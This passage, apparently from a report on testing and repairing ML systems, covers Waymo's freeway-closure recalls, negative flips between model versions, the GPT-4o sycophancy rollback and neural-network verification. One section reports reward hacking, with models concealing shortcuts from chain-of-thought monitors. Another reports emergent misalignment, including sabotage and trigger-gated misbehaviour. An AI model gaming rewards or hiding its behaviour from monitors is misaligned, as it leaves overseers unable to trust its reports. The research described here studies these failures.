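Companies now automate much more of this loop, as OpenAI does with its auditor agents and Waymo with its Critic. Automation makes it practical to run more rounds, and comparing failure rates across rounds shows how far the repairs reach. If a search finds failures in 30% of its attempts before any repair, 12% after the first repair and 5% after the second, the repairs are reaching cases that nobody trained on. If the rate stays near 30% while the model passes every case from earlier rounds, each repair is narrow. This comparison requires the search to be equally thorough in every round and the team to count failures before training on them.

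### Closed freeways in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo made a series of fixes for its trouble with freeway closures, and new failures followed each one. The company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. Its software engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

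On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, and five more such events happened on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had operational mitigations in place, including better awareness of freeway closures and a better response to them, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA.

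On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. It did not say how many of the seven events had each cause, although the first calls for changing the software's priorities and the second for improving its perception.

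Elliot Slade rode in a Waymo through a construction zone near San Francisco that month. He said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that lanes were merging, that there were signs and lights, and that the car sped up. The police chased it. His account fits either cause, since the car may have been trying to get clear of merging traffic, or the software may have treated the road ahead as open.

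The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy in general terms, as software improvements to keep cars out of construction zones and to detect when a car is in one, plus additional operating procedures. The amended version of 2 July, filed after every affected car had the new software, listed the changes to recognition, priorities and speed, as well as a better response to emergency vehicles. The cars slow down and respond better to emergency vehicles only when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, so much of the remedy depends on the improvement in recognition.

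Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. In one of these incidents, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 6 November Waymo tightened the limits on where and when its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks three days later. A restriction like this can also be narrow, since it protects only against closures in the places and at the times it covers.

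California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, for which it is still developing a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of the filing, reports that the recalled vehicles run the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth. The wider recall suggests that Waymo thinks sixth-generation cars could fail in the same way, though it does not show that any were involved in the eleven events.

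### One failure mode or several

The DMV described the Burlingame incident as part of a pattern that earlier corrective measures had not fixed, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In the same article, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The Straits Times reported that Waymo attributed the closed-lane recall to "unusual circumstances". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the company described the November recalls as standard steps as it moves into more complex driving.

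The DMV is right if failures are grouped by outcome, since Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway in April, May, October and November. But there may be several failure modes if they are grouped by mechanism. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the Bay Area they passed between cones, in at least some cases because the software gave priority to other hazards. Waymo's public description of the autumn defect, that a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, does not include a mechanism.

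An older incident shows how much the causes of these failures can vary. In April 2024, six Waymo cars got stuck on a closed freeway on-ramp in San Francisco. Waymo then used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver on board. The company said in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) that one car had pulled over in an area blocked by cones because its only other route was the freeway. It said other vehicles, some with human drivers, had followed that car in. Better recognition of ramp signs might not have prevented this.

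The word "isolated" does not seem to fit the cars. Seven entered closures on one day in May and three on 5 November, which is to be expected when every car runs the same software and meets the same roadworks. The word may fit the closures better. The thirteen events of April and May happened on only three dates, and the eleven in autumn may also involve just a few sites, while the cars must have handled a very large number of other closures correctly. Thirteen recordings from a handful of roadworks gave Waymo a small basis for a fix that has to work at every freeway closure.

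Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but the count in the November recall starts on 1 October. At the autumn rate of eleven events in 40 days, the 98 days in between would have produced about 27. If there were none, the June remedy may have worked on the closures the cars encountered that summer, and something may have changed afterwards. A later software release could have weakened the fix. Waymo also expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and this could have brought new kinds of closure. If there were summer events that aren't in the recall's count, the June remedy was more likely too narrow from the start.

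On the public evidence, the June remedy did not work for the closures in October and November, but it may still have corrected the causes Waymo identified in May. A failure with many causes can continue after some of them are fixed. If ten mechanisms each produced a tenth of the entries into closed lanes, a perfect fix for two of them would leave 80% of the entries.

California also counted an event that looks quite different, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow or hold back the traffic behind them, for example while someone clears debris. A traffic break may have no cones or signs. The June remedy's better response to emergency vehicles would have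 applied only if the software had identified the road as a construction zone.

On the same day, Waymo finished rolling out a different fix for how its cars respond to police. It followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. The car stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, then started moving again and hit another vehicle. Obeying a hand signal and staying behind a weaving patrol car both require the software to put police instructions above the ordinary rules of the road. A fix that made the cars follow police directions in general would have covered both, but one that only made them keep obeying a hand signal after losing sight of the officer would not have covered the patrol car.

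To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This condition is broader than the incidents, so replaying the eleven autumn events would not be enough to meet it. Waymo says it is continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The closures those cars encounter can serve as held-out cases, provided Waymo records how the software handles each closure before using that closure for training.

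### Removing a behaviour or only its visible sign

A fix can also fail by changing the evidence the oracle checks but not the behaviour. Google reported an example involving reward hacking when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut its developers did not intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text because models often mention their shortcuts in it.

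*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

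These figures allow a rough estimate of what different measurements would have shown. The table starts both the number of hacks and the word count at 100, and assumes that hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions.

| What a team might measure | Start of training | End of training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 | 61% fewer |
| Hacks the model mentions | 88.8 | 80.1 | 10% fewer |
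| All hacks | 100 | 126 | 26% more |
| Hacks the model does not mention | 11.2 | 45.9 | About four times as many |

Counting words would have shown a large improvement, and looking for any mention of a shortcut would have shown a small one, but the change was for the worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other one. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway because models tend to find more shortcuts as they become more capable.

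Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, according to a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Instead, Google uses what the monitors find to fix weaknesses in its training environments. This is slower than penalising each shortcut the monitors catch, but it removes the reward for the shortcut, much as OpenAI did when it deleted the reward signal that favoured goblins.

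Leaving a model's reasoning out of training may not protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in toy environments where researchers penalised models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final answers. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, even when it mattered for completing the task. The effect may be weaker in ordinary training, but a company that trains a model on its failed test outputs applies the same kind of pressure.

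A team can guard against this by keeping at least one measure of the failure out of training and basing it on what the model did rather than on the model's own description. For code, the team could run each solution on hidden inputs that a shortcut would get wrong. Google could tell that its penalty had not reduced hacking because it examined the solutions as well as the model's words.

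## New failures caused by an update

An update can remove the failure it was written for and still break something else. A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Regression suites exist to catch negative flips, but a team that checks only the total number of passes can miss most of them.

### Losses inside a gain

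Suppose the library engineer runs the old and new versions of her chatbot on the same 1,000 questions. The old one answers 900 correctly and the new one 930. She then compares the answers question by question.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The gain of 30 consists of 50 positive flips and 20 negative ones. From the two totals alone, she could tell only that there were between 0 and 70 negative flips. Every question also counts equally in the totals. If the 50 repaired answers concern obscure holidays and the 20 lost ones concern wheelchair access, the library may be worse off with the new version.

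Papers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image recognition and divides by all cases, which here gives 20/1,000, or 2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases the old version got right, which gives 20/900, or 2.2%. The choice matters more when the old version was poor. If it had answered only 100 questions correctly and the new version got 20 of those wrong, the rate would be 2% by the first method and 20% by the second.

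The engineer can use McNemar's test to judge whether the new version is more accurate. The test is based only on the 70 flips, not on the questions where the versions agree. If the two versions were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur about once in 2,300 comparisons. The result is therefore strong evidence of a real improvement. If she treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the same gain would be much weaker evidence, because chance would produce one at least as large about once in 60 comparisons. The test can also work on small suites. In an example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

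A favourable result on McNemar's test means only that repairs outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. An update with 100 repairs and 100 losses would get the same result as one that changed nothing.

### How often updates cause flips

Yan and colleagues trained the same image-recognition network twice, changing only the random starting weights. The two copies were equally accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are losses, a company that replaced one copy with the other would break 5.2% of cases with no gain in accuracy. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in language models. Retraining BERT with a new random seed caused negative flips in 2.3% to 4.2% of cases on four tasks. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports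 that as many as three in ten of an updated model's errors were new, about the same share as in the library example.

Later studies used larger models and real releases. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of open models after adapting them to the same tasks. Sheng and Lu tested five updates within families of open models. All five updates improved average accuracy, but they also caused new failures. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. In one of their general-knowledge examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

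In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how well a document answers a search query. They changed the model while keeping the instructions fixed, and compared its grades with people's. With the simpler of two sets of instructions, the negative flip rate was 28% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. The paper describes this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but its accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini got 58% of grades right, and losing 28% of those would lower accuracy by only 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

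| Update | Task | Accuracy | Negative flips, as a share of all cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base to BERT large | Spotting duplicate questions | 90.8% to 91.1% | 2.8% | Xie and colleagues |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 72.7% to 72.9% | 10.3% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | Choosing how a passage continues | 32.4% to 69.8% | 2.5% | Echterhoff and colleagues |
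| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Grading search results | About 58% to 37% | 28.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Grading search results | Roughly unchanged, near 49% | 2.3% | Yu and colleagues |

Accuracy barely moved in both the Llama and the Gemini update, but the Llama update caused more than four times as many negative flips. The Gemini versions were released close together and were refinements of one line of models, whereas Llama 2 was newly trained. Echterhoff and colleagues found more flips where accuracy improved less. This is partly because Phi 1 had few correct answers to lose, but Phi also lost a smaller share of its correct answers than Llama did, about 8% compared with about 14%.

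### Why an update breaks other things

Fixes to ordinary software also go wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of four large operating systems, including Linux. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong. The share was 39% for bugs that involve several parts of a program running at once. Developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the wrong fixes, so a company can reduce the problem by giving the work to people who know the code, but nobody knows a model's weights in that way.

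Flips in a learned model arise most directly because different behaviours depend on the same weights. Ma, Zou and colleagues measured this effect for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. On fact-checking questions, one Llama model gave in 33 percentage points less often after this training, but it became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown evidence. The parts of the network that drove the two behaviours overlapped substantially. Training on examples of both keeping correct answers and correcting wrong ones reduced the problem but did not remove it on every dataset.

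A model can also lose abilities that its new training doesn't exercise. Researchers call this forgetting. If the engineer trains her chatbot only on holiday questions, nothing rewards it for keeping its answers about printing fees, so changing the weights can change those answers too. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but only for behaviour that those examples cover.

Randomness in training causes the flips between otherwise identical copies. A model may score the right answer above a wrong one by only a small margin, and slightly different weights can reverse that order. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that when margins are small, even confident correct predictions can become wrong.

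Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, as when Waymo's August 2025 release combined with an older feature to send cars past school buses. Suppose three changes each push a model four units towards flattery, and the rest of its training can counteract ten units. Any one or two of the changes would pass a test for flattery, but all three together would fail. A team can't test all 1,024 combinations of ten changes, but it can test the one it intends to release.

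The remaining cause is software around the model that was tuned to the old version. Suppose the library's website shows an answer only if the chatbot reports at least 80% confidence. A new version that is more accurate but less confident would leave more visitors without an answer. When Yu and colleagues analysed regressions between Gemini versions, they found that, with one set of instructions, 4.6% occurred because the new model's output broke the format that the surrounding program expected. A company may also replace another component and keep the same language model. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the queries that get worse after a company replaces the retriever, the component that finds documents for a language model to use.

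A regression suite can have this dependency too. If a language model grades the tests, updating the grader can change the results even if the product has not changed, so the team has to check each new grader against human judgements.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some updates change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

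The broad effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the assistant's code was the same. So the model seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself. In another version of the experiment, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model then gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so it would have passed a test suite that didn't include the phrase.

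*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later paper by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, showed that training on text other than code, such as bad medical advice, can cause the same effect, even in much smaller models. The effect can be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by OpenAI researchers, reports that training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

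These experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a company fixing a fault would normally avoid. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments, where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, but it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users. After safety training on chat-style requests, it behaved well in chat-style tests and would have passed a regression suite made up of conversations, but it still misbehaved when it used tools to carry out tasks as an agent.

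### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that passed its tests but made a widely used model worse is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company prepared it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small training adjustments separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated that model.

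The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the feedback signal probably increased sycophancy further. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so this is an informed explanation rather than a measured result.

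The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests run without live users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had research under way on related problems, but its release process did not include a test for it.

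OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease and released the update. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because one of its measures was how often users gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on the same kind of feedback. The score was therefore likely to rise whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering.

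OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that the model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was not what it wanted. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

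OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests, improve its other evaluations and A/B tests, and measure more closely how well models follow its published principles for their behaviour. It would send some updates to volunteers first for feedback. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would announce even small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

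A sycophancy test would probably have caught this failure if it included conversations in which the user is right and supplies evidence, as well as ones in which the user is wrong. The obvious version checks only whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, so a model that never changes its answer would pass, including one with the damage that Ma and colleagues measured.

### Finding flips before release

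To find negative flips, a team has to keep the result of every test for every version and compare them case by case. This takes little extra work if the team already runs the suite, and it shows which behaviour changed, which a total can't do. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a model that answers questions about images was taught to decline unanswerable ones. One training method lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 0.37 percentage points, but the model lost 62 correct answers and gained 41.

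Sometimes the testing software causes the flips. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a Meta video model on 506 pairs of clips, asking it which clip in each pair was physically possible. They ran every test under four settings and changed only the testing program. Fixing a bug in how that program averaged scores moved accuracy by 0.2 points but changed the outcome of 11 tests. Another revision changed 214 outcomes and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, even though the number of correct results fell from 228 to 226, because more tests ended in a tie between settings and dropped out of the calculation. A change to the testing program, like a change to the test suite, therefore requires rerunning the old model.

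Random outputs create apparent flips when nothing has changed. Suppose both versions of the library chatbot answer each of 1,000 questions correctly 90% of the time. On each question, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old version is right and the new one is wrong. The engineer would see about 90 negative flips and 90 positive ones, even though the two versions are equally good.

Turning off the deliberate randomness reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same model twice with the same command on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Running the model on different hardware or software raised the figure to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Rounding caused these flips, because computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order. A team can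 measure this noise by running the old version twice and counting the flips, then check whether the new version produces more flips than that.

Running an individual question repeatedly can help show whether the new version does worse on it, but this takes many runs. If the success rate on one question has dropped from 90% to 70%, the engineer needs to run each version about 60 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold.

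Large suites produce false alarms. With 5,000 questions and a 5% significance threshold, about 250 will seem to have changed even if none has. A tester could use a threshold of 1 in 100,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite to about 5%, but this requires about 220 runs per question, or 1.1 million for each version. Running every question 60 times, then running only the flagged ones another 220 times and judging them on the new answers alone, takes fewer runs. If nothing has changed, the total is about 355,000 per version. The disadvantage is that a real drop has to show up in both rounds to be detected.

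Kübler and colleagues dealt with a similar problem across whole benchmarks by combining paired tests. One test pools all the questions, which works best when a model has become slightly worse at everything. Another uses the largest drop on any single benchmark, which works best when the loss is concentrated. Their methods detected a real loss of accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

They also argue that the number of flips is a poor sign of whether a model has got worse. Two compressed versions of the same model each flipped about 9% of scores, though only one lost accuracy. They are right about overall quality, but each test in a regression suite is there to protect a particular behaviour. If a negative flip persists through repeated runs, the team should investigate it even when a repair elsewhere cancels it out in the total.

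### Choosing which tests to run

In ordinary software, a team can often save time by rerunning only the tests that use the code it changed. This doesn't work for a retrained model, because retraining may change only the weights, and nearly every test uses them.

A system made of several learned modules gives testers more choice over what to retest after an update. In *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that carry out a task as a chain of skills, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. When a new module replaced an old one, they first tested it alone, and they retested the whole chain only when that test was inconclusive. On 48 updates, their method reached the right verdict 81% of the time, compared with 75% for retesting every chain, with half the testing effort. The difference is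 only three updates, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods were about equally accurate.

For many models, judging the answers takes far more time than running the tests. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care. The model can process thousands of records quickly, but a doctor may need 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction. The RiskBlend method puts the cases most likely to be regressions first, using signals such as how far the model's prediction moved between versions and how close the case is to earlier regressions. On average, it found negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) earlier than competing methods in all 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of update.

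RiskBlend's tests used fairly simple models that classify rows of data. Sheng and Lu had less success with language models. They looked for signals that could identify negative flips without anyone checking the answers, including the model's confidence and how much the update had changed its word probabilities. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of change helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal was best across all tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped. The two results are compatible because RiskBlend uses known flips from the current update to learn how much weight to give each signal. A team that has labelled some flips from its new version can do the same, but a signal that worked for the last update may not work for the next.

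Flips also occur on questions that were easy for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on one set of programming problems.

Dropping tests whose results never change also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions and found that nearly half the questions always gave the same result. They removed those questions and still caught 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model. That trade-off is good for detecting a general decline. It is riskier for a suite built from past failures, because the removed tests are often those the old version passed most reliably, and in this study they included 11% to 14% of the flips.

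### Reducing flips, and the cost

A company can also train the new version in a way that causes fewer new failures. In distillation, training penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs. Yan and colleagues used a form that applies a stronger penalty where the old model was right, since there is no point in copying its mistakes. When they retrained an image-recognition model this way, negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. However, distillation protects only the behaviour it measures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) notes that this method was not designed to preserve robustness, a model's resistance to inputs altered to cause errors.

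An ensemble combines the outputs of several separately trained models, so their random quirks partly cancel out. Yan and colleagues used ensembles for both the old and new versions, which reduced flips to 1.70% and lowered the overall error rate. But the new version had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, so it would need much more computation to run. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles worked better than distillation when the old and new models were of the same type, but distillation worked better when the new model was larger. This fits the causes of the flips, since averaging removes randomness but does not make a different model behave more like the old one.

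Echterhoff and colleagues developed a method that needs less computation, for language models that companies adapt to particular tasks by adding a small set of weights called an adapter. They train the new adapter further, pulling it towards the new model on each word it predicts correctly and towards the old model on each word it gets wrong. In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of cases and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. It worked less well when the old model was much weaker. In one such update, accuracy on school mathematics fell by three points and flips hardly changed. The method also does not cover updates that change how a model divides text into units, and it could pass on the old model's biases.

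When a fix only needs to stop some outputs, a company can leave the model unchanged and limit how many correct answers the fix may lose. Zhang did this for the model that had to decline unanswerable questions. A small classifier determines when to replace the model's answer with "none of the above", and Zhang set its threshold using separate examples.

| Threshold for declining | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost, out of 5,626 ordinary questions |
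|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 55% | 0 |
| Set to lose no correct answers | 62% | 0 |
| Set to lose at most 0.5% | 74% | 8 |
| Classifier's default | 92% | 298 |

Such a table shows the company how many good answers it loses for each improvement. The classifier can only replace answers with refusals, so it cannot correct a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

Finally, a company can keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In the best case, the old model recovered 29% of the negative flips, and overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The other two updates they highlighted showed no clear net gain, because the old model also failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly. The company also has to pay to run both models.

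Methods that rely on the old version need particular care after a safety fix, because the old version still has the fault. If the library's new chatbot is unsure about Easter Monday and passes the question to the old one, the visitor will again hear that the building is open. To prevent this, the company has to recognise every case of the repaired failure when it arrives and keep it away from the old model.

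## Guarantees that do not depend on sampling

No number of passed tests can rule out a recurrence of a failure. A company could instead prove a property of the network, add a separate mechanism that overrides the network, or keep the system away from the situation in which it failed. For driverless cars, all three approaches usually depend on whether the software recognises what is on the road ahead or someone predicts it.

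### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. For a neural network, engineers specify a region of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. A program called a solver then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the engineers have a new failing test. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

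*Reluplex* (2017) describes an early solver and its use on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table that took more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance, angle and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: weak and strong turns to either side, and "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs vary continuously, so a network could still go wrong between the tested points.

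Each network has 300 units. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive (on) or zero if it is not (off). If every unit's state were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 10^90. Reluplex starts by leaving the units undecided. It finds numbers that satisfy the linear equations, then adjusts any unit whose output does not match its input. It splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after several adjustments to that unit have failed. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere, and after splits on about 10% of the units, the rest often had only one possible state.

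With this method, the researchers proved on 42 networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving the two versions of this property took about eight hours and three and a half hours. Another property was false, and the solver took 11 hours to find an input that violated it. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The mistake was in the property, which shows that the usefulness of a proof depends on choosing the right property to check.

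### What current solvers can handle

Solvers have become much faster since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, where each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of those tools answered each of the 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within 116 seconds, including some that had originally taken days.

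| Networks in the 2026 competition | Weights | What the properties say |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | The advice is right over ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes |
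| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one pixel and all of them change |

The best tool answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It answered 80% of the questions about classifiers for 100 kinds of object, after the people who set them had removed the easiest ones. Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since some questions about VGG16, a large network, let only one pixel change. The transformers in the competition, which are the same type of network as language models, have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Proving a useful property of a whole chatbot, with billions of weights, is far beyond these tools.

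Solvers also have bugs. One new tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked the required evidence, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none in the main track, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. A smaller problem is that many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The competition organisers eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

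### Repairing a network with proof

A solver can find a fault but does not correct it. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced a method that changes a network's weights so that chosen inputs are guaranteed to give acceptable outputs. One of its examples is an image classifier that got 93.6% of ordinary test images right but only 18% of a set of unusually difficult photographs. It labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

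Repairing a network is difficult because changing a weight can alter both the number a unit passes on and whether the unit is on. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects with two copies of the network. The first stays fixed and determines which units are on, while the second computes the output. The output then varies linearly with the weights in any one layer of the second copy. Finding the smallest repair to that layer is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

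In their small worked example, a network with one input, x, gives −0.5 when x is 0.5 and −1 when x is 1.5. The first output should be between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If a, b and c are the changes to three weights, the new outputs are:

at x = 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5a

at x = 1.5: −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

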